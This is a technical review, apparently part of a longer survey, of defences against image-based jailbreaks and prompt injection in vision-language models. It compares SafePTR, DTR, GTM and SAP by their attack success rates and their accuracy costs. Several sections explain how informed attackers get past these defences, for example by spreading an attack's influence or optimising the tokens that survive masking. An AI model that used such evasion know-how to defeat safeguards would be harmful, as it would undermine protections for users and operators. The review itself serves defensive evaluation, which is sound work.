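The ablation doesn't show which version they ran. Restoration raised the MM-Vet score from 24.5 to 32.3 and the MME score from 1,428 to 1,538. Gains that large are easier to explain if the removed tokens were put back. But restoration also lowered the attack success rate, from 3.8% to 1.6% on FigStep and from 3.1% to 1.3% on MM-SafetyBench, and putting harmful tokens back should, if anything, have raised it. Anyone reimplementing SafePTR would need to check the code, because the two versions offer different protection.

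### SafePTR's results

The table gives attack success rates before and after adding SafePTR. The DeepSeek model is the smallest version, DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny.

| Model | JailBreakV | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.7% → 1.0% | 52.3% → 1.3% | 51.0% → 1.6% |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 58.3% → 6.5% | 44.7% → 8.0% | 53.4% → 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 72.7% → 2.5% | 59.4% → 3.5% | 54.4% → 0.4% |

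On LLaVA-1.5, 12% to 14% of attacks still succeeded against AdaShield's protective prompt. Immune, a defence that needed 71,000 training examples, reduced this to 2% to 4%, much closer to SafePTR's result.

*TraceRouter++* (2026), which presents a competing defence, lists two weaker results for SafePTR than the SafePTR paper does. The benchmarks appear to be the same, since the other figures match. For DeepSeek-VL2 on FigStep, it lists a defence rate of 90.2%, meaning that 9.8% of attacks succeeded instead of 0.4%. For MiniGPT-4 on JailBreakV, the rate is 87.4%, meaning that 12.6% succeeded instead of 6.5%. *TraceRouter++* describes both as previously reported results, so they may come from another version of the SafePTR paper. SafePTR looks effective on either set of figures, but less close to perfect on those in *TraceRouter++*.

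These attacks rely on harmful writing, generated pictures and manipulative prompts. Some JailBreakV images consist of noise, but the noise isn't optimised against the model. The results therefore provide little evidence about the perturbation-based attacks that GTM targets. There is also no obvious reason why a token distorted by pixel changes should lie far from a safety instruction.

Pruning largely preserved performance on clean inputs. MM-Vet scores rose slightly on all three models, from 30.3 to 32.3 on LLaVA-1.5, 18.1 to 18.8 on MiniGPT-4 and 51.3 to 53.0 on DeepSeek-VL2. A two-point gain on 218 questions is only about four more right answers, too few to conclude that pruning makes these models better. The MME perception score rose from 742 to 796 on MiniGPT-4 and barely changed on DeepSeek-VL2.

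On the MM-Vet questions that require reading text, DeepSeek-VL2's score fell from 56.7 to 49.9, but its total score doesn't show this loss because its object recognition improved. LLaVA-1.5 gained two points on the reading questions.

SafePTR is also fast, adding 0.15 seconds to LLaVA-1.5's 3.52 seconds per answer. This is plausible because only two layers run twice.

### DTR: turning tokens down until the model recognises harm

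DTR searches for a set of token weights that makes the model more likely to refuse, rather than scoring tokens and removing the top few.

The search needs a measure of that inclination. Jiang and colleagues ran 32 harmful and 32 harmless text prompts through the model, recorded the last token's hidden state at a chosen layer, and subtracted the harmful average from the harmless one:

d = μ_harmless − μ_harmful

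The further a hidden state lies along d, the more it resembles that of a harmless request. Adding an image to a harmful request tends to shift the state in that direction, which is one explanation for why image jailbreaks work. Earlier defences estimated this shift by replacing the image with a caption and comparing the two states, but captioning takes time and can miss the details that make the attack work.

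DTR avoids captions by asking how far it can push the state back. It gives each image token a weight α_i between 0 and 1 and looks for the weights that minimise

L(α) = f(x(α))·d / ‖d‖ + λ‖f(x) − f(x(α))‖₂

Here f(x) is the last token's hidden state for the original input and f(x(α)) its state after reweighting. The left-hand term falls as the request looks more harmful to the model. The right-hand term penalises large changes to the hidden state, so that ordinary questions come through mostly intact, and λ sets the balance between them. The procedure is short:

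1. Set every weight to 1.
2. Compute the gradient of L with respect to the weights, move them a small step downhill and clip them to the range from 0 to 1. Do this four times.
3. Delete any token whose weight has fallen below a threshold.
4. Let the model answer with the remaining weights in place.

The team hoped that a harmless request couldn't be pushed far towards refusal. They tested this on 100 jailbreaks from HADES, a benchmark of harmful requests with generated or altered images, and 100 ordinary questions from MM-Vet. The jailbreaks moved much further towards refusal, and the gap widened with more steps. This supports the idea, though the two sets also differ in subject and style. A harmless question about a weapon would be a harder test.

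It is puzzling that the defence works so well, because the published settings allow only small changes to the weights. The optimiser, AdamW, changes each weight by at most about the learning rate per step, so after four steps at the published rate of 0.01, no weight could be much below 0.96. A learning rate of 0.001 would leave every weight above 0.99, yet the success rate of the strongest HADES attack still fell from 56.9% to 22.8% at that rate.

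Deletion doesn't seem to explain this, because the team found that deleting from 0% to 50% of the tokens made little difference to safety. Perhaps tiny coordinated changes to hundreds of tokens are enough to make the model refuse, just as tiny changes to many pixels are enough for an attack. Or the code may differ from the description. If the changes are that small, DTR works by moving the whole image towards a refusal more than by suppressing a few bad tokens.

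It is also not entirely clear what the weights multiply. Jiang and colleagues describe DTR as adjusting the key-value cache, which stores keys and values so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new word, but their formula multiplies the visual tokens themselves. As the halving examples above showed, scaling a key, a value or a whole hidden state can have quite different effects.

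### DTR's attack results

The table compares attack success rates under DTR and AdaShield on two 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA, one built on Llama 2 and the other, LLaVA-1.5, built on Vicuna.

| Attack | Llama 2: no defence | AdaShield | DTR | Vicuna: no defence | AdaShield | DTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, generated picture | 31.4% | 7.5% | 8.9% | 41.7% | 5.2% | 4.7% |
| HADES, picture and perturbation | 44.9% | 5.5% | 4.8% | 75.3% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
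| HADES, picture, perturbation and writing | 56.9% | 17.6% | 15.9% | 80.8% | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| MM-SafetyBench, picture and writing | 74.5% | 13.6% | 10.0% | 78.2% | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| JailBreakV, noise image | 10.6% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 56.5% | 17.4% | 15.2% |

DTR stops most of the attacks, but a protective prompt works about as well. DTR also defended well against optimised perturbations, which SafePTR's main tests did not include. On larger models, DTR cut the success rate of the strongest HADES attack from 23.1% to 3.5% on InternVL-2.5-26B, but only from 11.2% to 8.4% on Llama 4 Scout.

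The choice of layer made a moderate difference. On the Llama 2 version, the strongest HADES attack succeeded 27.6% of the time with DTR at layer 1, 15.9% at layer 14 and 18.1% at layer 28.

When a harmful instruction came with a safe image, DTR cut the share of VLGuard replies without a recognisable refusal from 66.5% to 7.4%. Jiang and colleagues describe this headline result as a drop in harmfulness judged by a language model, but their appendix shows that it measures refusals. The judge found harmful content in only 4.7% of replies without DTR and 3.1% with it, so most of the replies that DTR turned into refusals weren't harmful.

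The team also tested an informed attacker, who added a perturbation designed to limit how far DTR could push the state back. On 50 HADES requests, this attack succeeded 68% of the time without DTR and 18% with it, only three requests more than the ordinary attack's 12% against DTR. The result is encouraging, but the attacker targeted DTR's measure of the shift and didn't optimise the perturbation through the complete defence to produce a harmful reply.

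### What DTR costs on ordinary questions

DTR's main advantage over AdaShield is that it does less damage to ordinary answers. These are MM-Vet scores for the Llama 2 version:

| Skill | No defence | AdaShield | DTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 33.4 | 30.9 | 30.6 |
| Mathematics | 29.2 | 18.5 | 23.8 |
| Spatial awareness | 36.8 | 31.2 | 39.1 |
| Recognition | 50.3 | 36.2 | 50.3 |
| Knowledge | 43.5 | 32.7 | 40.7 |
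| Writing | 45.0 | 34.4 | 44.4 |

Jiang and colleagues call DTR's losses on reading, mathematics and knowledge negligible, but the drop of 5.4 points in mathematics is large for that description. The DTR column matches the results they list elsewhere for λ = 1.0, not for the default of 0.1. At the default, the mathematics score is 27.7, a much smaller loss. However, the listed scores for λ = 0.1 and λ = 5.0 are identical on all six skills, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

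On MME, LLaVA-1.5's perception score fell from 1,474 to 1,449 and its reasoning score rose from 278 to 285. The average answer to an MM-Vet question took 4.01 seconds instead of 3.65.

To show why each token needs its own weight, the team also tried giving every token the same weight. They asked the Llama 2 version to describe a picture of a man and a dog in a burning building. At a weight of 0.5, the model added a fire extinguisher that wasn't there. At 0.3 it described a cosy room with a fireplace, and at 0.1 a man with a torch outside a warehouse. DTR's description also includes the imaginary fire extinguisher, although the team marks that description as accurate.

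## What is lost on ordinary images

In most systems nearly every image is harmless, so a defence that runs on every image usually has no attack to stop. How much it harms the model's performance on harmless images depends on how much redundant information they contain, and on whether the defence removes that or the information the model was using.

### How many tokens a model can spare

Neighbouring patches of a photograph tend to look alike, and the encoder mixes information between them, so several tokens can often support the same answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured this redundancy in LLaVA in their work on token compression. The table gives accuracy on unattacked images, averaged over five compression methods, with 1,000 questions per benchmark.

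| Image tokens kept | VQA-v2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|
| 576 (all) | 74.5% | 57.5% |
| 192 | 73.4% | 56.7% |
| 64 | 69.8% | 53.4% |
| 16 | 61.6% | 40.1% |
| 0 (no image) | 44.3% | 10.3% |

Cutting two thirds of the tokens lowered the score on each benchmark by about one point. LLaVA answered 44% of the VQA-v2 questions from their wording alone (bottom row), so the image added only 30 points. Keeping 64 tokens preserved 84% of that gain on VQA-v2 and 91% of the equivalent gain on TextVQA. With 16 tokens, the shares fell to 57% and 63%.

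Newer models may have fewer redundant image tokens. Qwen2.5-VL merges neighbouring patches before they reach the language model, so it needed only 144 tokens for an image of the same size. When three compression methods halved that number, average accuracy fell from 70.3% to 62.5% on TextVQA and from 65.5% to 56.9% on VQA-v2. LLaVA's accuracy fell far less, even with a larger share of its tokens removed.

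However, all these methods try to keep the informative tokens, while GTM removes the most influential 5%. Having many redundant tokens in an image doesn't help if the defence removes ones that aren't redundant.

### Removing the tokens that matter most

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, compared the two kinds of removal on clean photographs. They asked models to name the objects in a picture or to give the coordinates of a box around one of them. They then replaced some of the image tokens with an average token, choosing either random tokens or those with the highest integrated gradients for the correct answer.

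| Model and task | No removal | Top 4% by gradient | Random 4% | Random 48% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, naming | 58.1% | 48.4% | 57.4% | 54.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, locating | 35.3% | 22.1% | 35.6% | 25.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, naming | 65.3% | 54.7% | 64.7% | 61.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, locating | 47.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% | 34.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, naming | 83.3% | 77.5% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, locating | 72.6% | 43.6% | 72.3% | 59.0% |

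In every row, removing 4% of the tokens, chosen by gradient, did more damage than removing almost half of them at random. Locating things in the image suffered most, and GTM's published tests don't score it separately. A system that has to click on a button or guide a robot's arm could therefore lose more accuracy than it loses on question-answering benchmarks.

These figures, like those from the similar experiment by Neo and colleagues, probably overstate the loss GTM would cause, because the gradients targeted the correct answer and the models couldn't guess the objects from context.

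The experiment also shows why an object often survives masking. Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced the tokens inside each object but left a rim one token wide, and naming accuracy fell by less than three points on all three models. Replacing every token that touched the object cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 58.1% to 19.4%. The average object touched about 8% of the tokens, or 46 of LLaVA's 576. GTM masks only 29, so it can't erase an object of that size even if every token it masks lies on the object. Some of the tokens ranked highest by gradient lie elsewhere, and replacing the top 8% by gradient lowered accuracy only to 44.0%.

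A small object has no such protection. The objects in the photographs that Neo and colleagues used touched about 13 tokens on average, well within GTM's allowance. When those tokens were replaced, LLaVA-1.5 lost only a third of its correct answers to questions such as "What is on the bed?" Also replacing the ring of tokens around the object raised the loss to 87%. The encoder evidently copies some information about an object into the neighbouring tokens, but not much farther.

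### Writing, tiny objects and counting

Some questions depend on details that appear in only one place. If the defense removes the token covering the last digit of a price, the model may not be able to recover that digit from the rest of the receipt. Two papers on pruning for speed found the same pattern. *Bifocal* (2026) reports that some of ten pruning methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B lost almost nothing on general tasks but degraded severely or collapsed on tasks that need fine detail. *VPRune* (2026) removed 70% of the tokens and kept about 95% of the original performance on average. Its largest leads over the next-best method were 8.5 points on TextVQA and 11.6 on ChartQA, a test of reading charts. By contrast, several methods stayed near their original scores on a test of whether models report objects that aren't there.

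That seems to conflict with LLaVA's good results on TextVQA with only 64 tokens. Part of the explanation may be that LLaVA processes every picture at 336 by 336 pixels, so the text it can read is mostly large and covers several tokens.

Far fewer image tokens can be removed from full pages of text without lowering accuracy, because a model that has to transcribe everything needs even the tokens it attends to least. *RTPrune* (2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR, a model for transcribing documents, by deleting the 25% of image tokens that received the least attention at one layer at a time. Deleting them in any of the first nine layers substantially lowered accuracy, and the results were good only in the last three.

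The layer matters for shorter reading tasks too. *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* (2025) deleted all the image tokens at successive layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Accuracy was highest with deletion at layer 20 on general benchmarks, but around layer 27 on TextVQA and OCRBench. The model used image tokens in later layers to read text than to answer simpler questions, which would help explain why OOD-VTP, which prunes at a middle layer, lost so much on OCRBench. The same paper found that Qwen2.5-VL uses image tokens in deeper layers than the weaker LLaVA-1.5 does, so the stronger model may be more sensitive to what a defence removes.

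Counting should be hard for a similar reason. If there are seven birds on a wire and the defence removes one, the model can't tell from the other six that it was there. A total stored elsewhere in the image could help, and Neo and colleagues found number words when they decoded background tokens in a picture of apples. But replacing those tokens didn't change the model's description, so the model apparently wasn't using them. Zhang and colleagues report no separate counting score for GTM, so the size of this loss is unknown.

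### GTM's measured loss

In the main text of the GTM paper, Zhang and colleagues describe "virtually no performance degradation" on MM-Vet. The appendix gives less flattering figures for Qwen2-VL-7B:

| Benchmark | No defence | GTM | Loss in points | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet | 62.3 | 56.8 | 5.5 | 8.8% |
| HR-Bench-4K | 67.62% | 61.75% | 5.87 | 8.7% |

The main text bases its claim of virtually no loss on a chart of MM-Vet scores by skill. The paper doesn't say which model the chart describes, so it may not be the model in the appendix. Still, the appendix reports a loss of almost 9% on the same benchmark, which is hard to describe as virtually no loss, and it is the safer guide for anyone thinking of using GTM.

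A comparison with removing a random 5% of tokens, which is missing, would also show how much of the loss comes from the ranking. In the tests by Schaumlöffel and colleagues, removing 4% at random lowered scores by a point at most, while removing tokens by gradient lowered naming scores by 6 to 11 points. GTM's loss is closer to the loss from gradient-based removal. The tasks and models differ, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that GTM's score picks out tokens that the model uses on clean images.

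Those tokens probably vary in usefulness. *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike* (2026) sorts visual tokens into "alive", "sink" and "dead" ones. Protecting the alive tokens from pruning improved three speed-oriented methods by more than 1%, while protecting sinks made little difference to two of them. If many of GTM's top-ranked tokens are sinks, masking them does little harm on ordinary images. Zhang and colleagues don't report what kinds of token GTM usually masks.

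The paper recommends masking 5% of image tokens because masking more lowered the MM-Vet score and added little protection. The 5.5-point loss in the appendix occurs at this recommended setting, so masking 5% still reduces performance.

Other experiments also give little reason to expect that masking fewer than 5% of tokens is harmless. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues removed tokens ranked by gradient, LLaVA-1.5-7B's naming score fell 5.4 points with the first 1% of tokens and only 4.3 more with the next 3%. Neo and colleagues found a later but steeper decline. LLaVA lost 7% of its correct answers when they replaced 10 of its 576 tokens, chosen by gradient, 18% when they replaced 20, and half when they replaced 40. GTM's 29 tokens would fall between 20 and 40, where the decline was steepest, though GTM uses a different gradient. An operator could try masking 2% or 3%, but would also have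 to measure the loss of protection.

SafePTR faced a similar loss on MM-Vet and recovered it by restoring information after pruning. GTM has no such step.

### Does GTM hit tiny objects harder?

Zhang and colleagues chose HR-Bench-4K to answer the objection that removing tokens disproportionately affects small objects. Its images measure 4,032 by 4,032 pixels, and its questions concern details that may occupy very little of the image. The defense lowered the score by 5.87 points, compared with 5.5 on MM-Vet. The researchers conclude that the effect on small objects is not disproportionate, because information about even a tiny object is spread over several tokens.

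The result does rule out a collapse in accuracy. If Qwen2-VL reads such an image at full size, it produces a grid of 144 by 144 tokens, or about 20,700, and GTM masks about 1,000 of them. An object 100 pixels wide would cover perhaps 20 tokens, so GTM masks many times more than it needs to hide the object. If its ranking regularly singled out that object, accuracy should have fallen by much more than six points.

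The claim that tiny objects fare no worse than others is harder to support once we account for guessing. HR-Bench-4K questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The 5.87 points GTM loses there are about 14% of the undefended model's score above that level. MM-Vet's open-ended questions are much harder to guess, so the loss there stays close to 9%. By this measure, GTM does reduce performance more on tiny objects, but the difference could be due to chance because MM-Vet has only 218 questions.

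MM-Vet is also a poor control, because some of its questions require reading text or noticing details. A fairer test would compare answers about large and small objects in the same photographs. Schaumlöffel and colleagues made this kind of comparison using InternVL3.5, which receives each picture as a small overview plus several enlarged tiles. Removing an object's tokens from the overview lowered the locating score by 64.8% for small objects and 26.1% for large ones. Removing them from the tiles lowered it by 54.3% for small objects and slightly raised it for large ones.

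The same experiment shows that InternVL3.5's two views of an image give it redundancy that LLaVA-1.5 lacks. Across objects of all sizes, its naming score fell by 50 points when an object's tokens were removed from both views, but by less than 10 when they were removed from only one. A defence that masked tokens in only one view would leave the other for the model to use, but an attack could use it too.

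### What purification does to writing

DiffPure damages ordinary images differently, by adding noise to the whole picture and then having a diffusion model remove it. A sofa usually still looks like a sofa afterwards, but small changes to the strokes of a letter or digit can turn it into a different character. Zhang and colleagues found that DiffPure lowered MM-Vet scores markedly, most of all on questions that require reading.

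One of the paper's examples uses a set of drawing instructions. Asked what to draw in the fourth step, Qwen2-VL correctly answered "a nose" without a defence and with GTM, but after DiffPure it told the user to draw a picture. In another example, the user wants the total price of a bottle of Merlot at $139.99 and a bottle of Cabernet at $109.99. The model gave the right total of $249.98 without a defence and with GTM, but $233.98 after DiffPure. The wrong price is the more troubling mistake because the user couldn't tell from the answer that it was wrong.

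Zhang and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate DiffPure's failures, so the examples don't show how often GTM fails in similar ways. But the two methods should fail differently. DiffPure can distort all the writing in an image, while GTM leaves 95% of the tokens untouched but may remove the one that contains a crucial digit. For a system that reads receipts or screenshots, GTM looks clearly preferable. On photographs without writing, DiffPure's disadvantage is likely to be smaller, though DiffPure is still slower.

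### Selecting stable or random tokens

A defence could also change the rule a model uses to choose which tokens to keep. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried two alternative rules with VisionZip, a compression method that normally keeps the tokens receiving the most attention in the vision encoder.

One rule favours tokens whose attention stays stable. It adds slight random noise to the image four times, records the attention a_i that each token receives and computes

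s_i = mean(a_i) − 2 × standard deviation(a_i)

A token with average attention of 0.012 and a standard deviation of 0.003 scores 0.006. A token with a lower average of 0.010 but a standard deviation of 0.001 scores 0.008, so it ranks higher.

To keep 64 tokens, the other rule picks at random from the 128 with the most attention, so that an attacker can't predict exactly which will remain. The table shows VQA-v2 accuracy on clean images and under CAGE, the attack designed for compressed models.

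| Tokens kept | Usual rule | Stable tokens | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 74.5% / 49.4% | 74.1% / 48.2% | 74.3% / 50.7% |
| 192 | 73.4% / 46.5% | 72.7% / 49.9% | 72.8% / 48.6% |
| 128 | 72.1% / 45.1% | 70.9% / 50.0% | 72.1% / 47.6% |
| 64 | 69.3% / 43.0% | 68.3% / 48.4% | 69.1% / 46.6% |
| 32 | 68.4% / 43.1% | 66.9% / 45.3% | 68.0% / 46.1% |
| 16 | 63.2% / 42.7% | 61.9% / 45.5% | 63.5% / 42.8% |

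Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that robustness trades off against information. Tokens that barely react to noise, such as those covering a plain wall, tend to carry little information about the scene, and they write that preferring such tokens ends up "substantially degrading clean performance".

The paper's experiment doesn't show a severe trade-off between robustness and accuracy on clean images. Favouring stable tokens lowered clean accuracy by about one point, and choosing tokens at random lowered it by about 0.2. Even the one-point loss is uncertain, because accuracy under attack moved by up to 1.3 points in the table's top row, where all 576 tokens were kept and neither rule should have had any effect. Some loss is still likely, since the stable rule scored lower on clean images at every setting and plain walls are surely less informative than faces.

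Both rules recover little of the lost accuracy. With 64 tokens, CAGE cut accuracy by 26 points. Favouring stable tokens restored about five of those points and lowered clean accuracy by one, which is a good trade-off.

### When the protection is worth the loss

GTM offers a larger benefit at a larger cost, so its value depends on how common attacks are. Let c be the share of clean images on which GTM turns a right answer into a wrong one, b the reduction in the attack success rate, and L the harm of a successful attack compared with a wrong answer. GTM breaks even when the share of attacked images, p, is

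p = c / (c + bL)

As an illustration, c could be the 5.87-point loss on HR-Bench-4K, and b the 81.8-point drop in jailbreak success, from 82.73% to 0.91%, at a pixel budget of 32. If a successful attack is as bad as a wrong answer, GTM is worth using once 6.7% of images are attacks. Few systems are attacked nearly that often. If a successful attack is 100 times worse, the threshold falls to 0.07%, or about one image in 1,400.

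The value of L therefore matters far more than the exact size of the loss. A successful attack on an assistant that describes holiday photographs might do little harm. An attack on one that can send email could leak private messages, so an L of 100 may be much too low.

Running GTM only on suspicious images changes the calculation. CleanSight, the backdoor defence of Zhang, Yang and colleagues, already prunes only the inputs that it flags. Suppose a detector correctly flags a share t of attacks and wrongly flags a share f of clean images. The threshold becomes

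p = fc / (fc + tbL)

The attention-based detector of Zhang, Liu and colleagues flagged 91% of attacks and 3% of clean images, or 93% and 8% when they set its threshold using a different attack. These are the resulting break-even points:

| When GTM runs | Attack as bad as a wrong answer | Attack 100 times worse |
|---|---|---|
| On every image | 6.7% | 0.07% |
| On flagged images | 0.24% | 0.0024% |
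| On flagged images, unfamiliar attack | 0.63% | 0.0064% |

If 100 out of 100,000 images were attacks, running GTM on every image would stop 82 attacks and spoil about 5,900 ordinary answers. Running it only on flagged images would stop 74 attacks and spoil about 180 ordinary answers, which would be a much better tradeoff for most operators.

If GTM runs only on flagged images, it never runs on the 9% of attacks that the detector misses, so running it on every image is sometimes better. If an attack is considered 100 times worse than a wrong answer, this is the case once about 0.8% of images are attacks. A public service under sustained attack could exceed that rate, and its operator could switch GTM on for all images while the attack lasts.

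The calculation assumes that the detector works as well on jailbreak images as on the attacks used to test it, which only aimed to make the model answer wrongly. Nobody has published a test of the two methods together. The calculation also assumes that GTM damages the clean images flagged by mistake no more than it damages clean images on average. But the detector looks for attention spread over many tokens, and a harmless page of dense text might well show that pattern. If so, a disproportionate share of the false alarms would be images that masking harms most.

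## Attacks the defence is expected to miss

Most of GTM's published results come from tests in which the attacker didn't know about the defence, an assumption that favours GTM. Zhang and colleagues have released their code, so anyone attacking an open model can download the weights, run GTM themselves and keep adjusting an image until the attack succeeds.

Other attacks may get through even if the attacker doesn't know about GTM, because they work through the text prompt, visible writing in the image, or more tokens than a 5% mask can cover.

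### Attackers who know about GTM

An informed attacker has two broad options. They can spread the attack's influence over more tokens, so that no small group matters much, or build the image so that the tokens left after masking are still enough for the attack to work. Zhang and colleagues tried both in their jailbreak tests, and the table gives the attack success rates.

| Pixel budget | No defence | GTM, unaware attacker | GTM, attacker spreads influence | GTM, attacker optimises what survives |
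|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 82.73% | 0.91% | 4.55% | 19.09% |
| 64 | 68.18% | 0.00% | 26.36% | 31.82% |

If these tests used 110 requests, as the percentages suggest, the unaware attacker succeeded once at a budget of 32 and never at 64, while the attacker who optimised the tokens that survive removal succeeded 21 and 35 times. GTM still blocked most attacks at the smaller budget and about half at the larger one. Zhang and colleagues fairly describe this as "a certain degree of protection", but it is far from the "near zero" in their abstract.

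Spreading the influence hardly worked at a budget of 32 but worked quite well at 64. Perhaps an attacker with little room to change the pixels has to rely on the few most sensitive tokens, while one with more room can use others. Two budgets are too few to establish this. But the results show that some successful attacks don't depend on the 5% of tokens that GTM removes.

The real success rates are probably higher, because the table counts each method separately. An attacker could make both images and use whichever one works for a given request. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends counting an example as broken if any of the attacks breaks it. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often both methods succeed on the same request, so at a budget of 64 the combined rate could be from 31.82% to 58.18%.

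The GTM paper also stops both attacks after 1,000 optimisation steps. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether success rises, since an attacker who can run a short attack can usually run a longer one. The GTM paper reports no such check, although it runs a different attack for 10,000 steps, so longer runs were evidently possible.

Another reason for caution is that attack success in the undefended column falls as the budget grows, which Carlini and colleagues list as a sign of a flawed attack. The informed attacks share the same test set-up, so a better optimiser might well improve them too.

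Partial protection can still be worth having. The earlier break-even calculation used a budget of 32 and treated an attack as 100 times as bad as a wrong answer. Under those assumptions, GTM did more good than harm once more than 0.07% of images were attacks. Against the stronger informed attack, that threshold rises only to 0.09%.

But that calculation assumes that attackers send their images without testing them first. Someone attempting a jailbreak controls both the image and the question, so they can test images on their own copy of the model, replace any that fail, and send only what works. Prompt injection is harder to test in advance because the attacker usually doesn't know what the user will ask, and GTM's choice of tokens depends on the question. Zhang and colleagues tested informed attackers only on jailbreaks, so nobody knows how much this difficulty helps the defender.

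OOD-VTP and DTR also let some informed attacks through, but the attacks and models differ too much to rank the three defences.

### When the optimiser fails

Zhang and colleagues also tried to optimise an image through a smoothed version of the whole defence, but the attack had made no meaningful progress after 10,000 steps. They suggest that the gradients from the smoothed mask conflicted with those for the attacker's goal.

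This is stronger evidence about the search than about GTM. A suitable image may exist even if that optimiser can't find it, and researchers have mistaken a failed search for a robust defence before. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined a defence for image classifiers called k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which signals survive, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to what happens a short distance away.

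In its original evaluation, that defence had 13.1% accuracy under attack with an ordinary classifier and 50.0% with an adversarially trained one. Tramèr and colleagues first ran a standard attack for 400 steps instead of the original 40, but its progress was erratic. They then used an attack that considered the model's behaviour over a wider region around each image, which reduced accuracy to 0% and 0.16% respectively.

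Like k-Winners-Take-All, GTM depends on a ranking, so a small change to the image can switch which tokens it removes. But the version of k-Winners-Take-All that Tramèr and colleagues attacked zeroed 90% of the signals in every layer, whereas GTM zeroes 5% of the image tokens once. GTM should therefore behave less erratically, which if anything makes it easier to attack, and the two simpler methods did get past it.

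An attack that doesn't use gradients would be a useful check. Carlini and colleagues recommend this check because a defence can make gradients uninformative without making the model any safer. The GTM paper reports no such test.

### A precedent from face recognition

GTM follows earlier defences based on attribution, which means tracing an output back to the parts of the input or network that produced it. One example Zhang and colleagues cite is AmI, a detector for face-recognition networks that Tao, Ma and colleagues built in *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018).

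Tao and colleagues reasoned that a network should recognise a face by its eyes, nose and mouth, while an attack must work through features that people can't interpret. They counted a neuron as a nose neuron if its activation changed when they swapped different noses into one face, and stayed the same when they put one nose into different faces.

The detector used a second copy of the network in which these neurons, and those for the other facial features, had more influence and the rest had less. It flagged an image if the two copies identified the person in it differently. Tao and colleagues reported that it caught 94% of attacks of seven kinds and wrongly flagged 9.91% of ordinary images.

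A few months later, *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) showed that the detector was not robust. Carlini made images that the original network misidentified with high confidence, checked whether the second copy happened to make the same mistake, and tried again if it didn't. The attack was not designed around the detector, yet it always succeeded eventually, after a median of 25 attempts. The detector flagged none of the resulting images, although it did flag some ordinary faces.

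Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) later found, in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, that the detector depended heavily on a setting that controls how much it strengthens the chosen neurons. With the default value of 60, they caught between 19% and 66% of the original paper's attacks, depending on the type. They could reproduce the published rates of 85% to 98% only by choosing a different value for each type of attack. They also reproduced Carlini's result at the default value, but reported that the detector caught every image when they changed the value to 5.

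The new value helps the defence less than it seems to. Ma and colleagues chose it after they had the attack images, and they report no false-alarm rate for it. They also did not let the attacker respond to the change. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that when a defender modifies a defence after an evaluation, the next attacker should know about the new version.

None of this shows that GTM fails in the same way. GTM removes tokens instead of comparing two networks, so Carlini's attack doesn't apply to it directly. Zhang and colleagues also used the same 5% mask throughout, so their results don't depend on retuning the defence for each attack.

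The weakness of the starting assumption does carry over. Tao and colleagues observed how existing attacks behaved and assumed that attacks in general behave that way. The sliding-window evidence for GTM has the same weakness, because it comes from images whose makers had no reason to avoid relying on a few tokens.

Testing against informed attackers is necessary, but a defence can pass its designers' tests and still fail later. Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen defences they studied, although nearly all the designers had already tried informed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve defences for language models, with success rates above 90% for most, although the rates in most of the original evaluations were near zero. The 19% and 32% for GTM are therefore best read as the least that an informed attacker can achieve.

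### An untested argument for SAP

Wang and colleagues didn't test SAP against attackers who know about the defence, leaving that to future work. In an appendix, they acknowledge that such knowledge always gives attackers new options, but argue that getting past SAP would take a lot of effort because the attacker would have to work out which background tokens it restores and which tokens it treats as suspicious. Both depend on the underlying pruning method, and operators can use any of more than 100 methods or combine several.

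The argument relies on the attacker not knowing which pruning method the operator uses. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some information secret, but only if it is easy to replace and impossible to discover by querying the system. A pruning method is a poor secret by that standard, because an operator picks it for speed and accuracy and can't readily change it every day, and an attacker could try the popular ones.

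SAP also restores background tokens at random. This is a better secret because the choice is new each time, but Carlini and colleagues warn that an attack built to work across a moderate number of random choices will often work on new ones.

Many attackers don't need to target SAP to get past it. FigStep jailbreaks, which weren't designed to evade SAP, still succeeded 35% to 48% of the time with SAP added, depending on the pruning method.

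Attacker labels vary between papers, so comparing results requires checking what each paper assumes about the attacker. Malik and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who has the model's weights and gradients but doesn't know what the operator does to incoming images. Elsewhere the term usually means an attacker who can only send inputs and read replies.

### Jailbreaks that also use the text

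GTM changes only image tokens, so it can't remove an attack from the user's text. Zhang and colleagues tested GTM against BAP and UMK, two jailbreak methods that alter both the image and the text. The table gives attack success rates.

| Defence | BAP | UMK |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.91% | 98.18% |
| ASTRA | 22.73% | 45.45% |
| CIDER | 30.91% | 0.00% |
| ECSO | 23.64% | 10.00% |
| Guard | 22.73% | 26.36% |
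| GTM | 20.91% | 24.55% |

GTM has the lowest attack success rate for BAP, but it prevented only about a third of the attacks that succeeded without a defence. The other defences work quite differently and did no better, which suggests that much of BAP's success in this test came from its wording. Testing this would require pairing BAP's text with an unaltered image, and the researchers report no such control.

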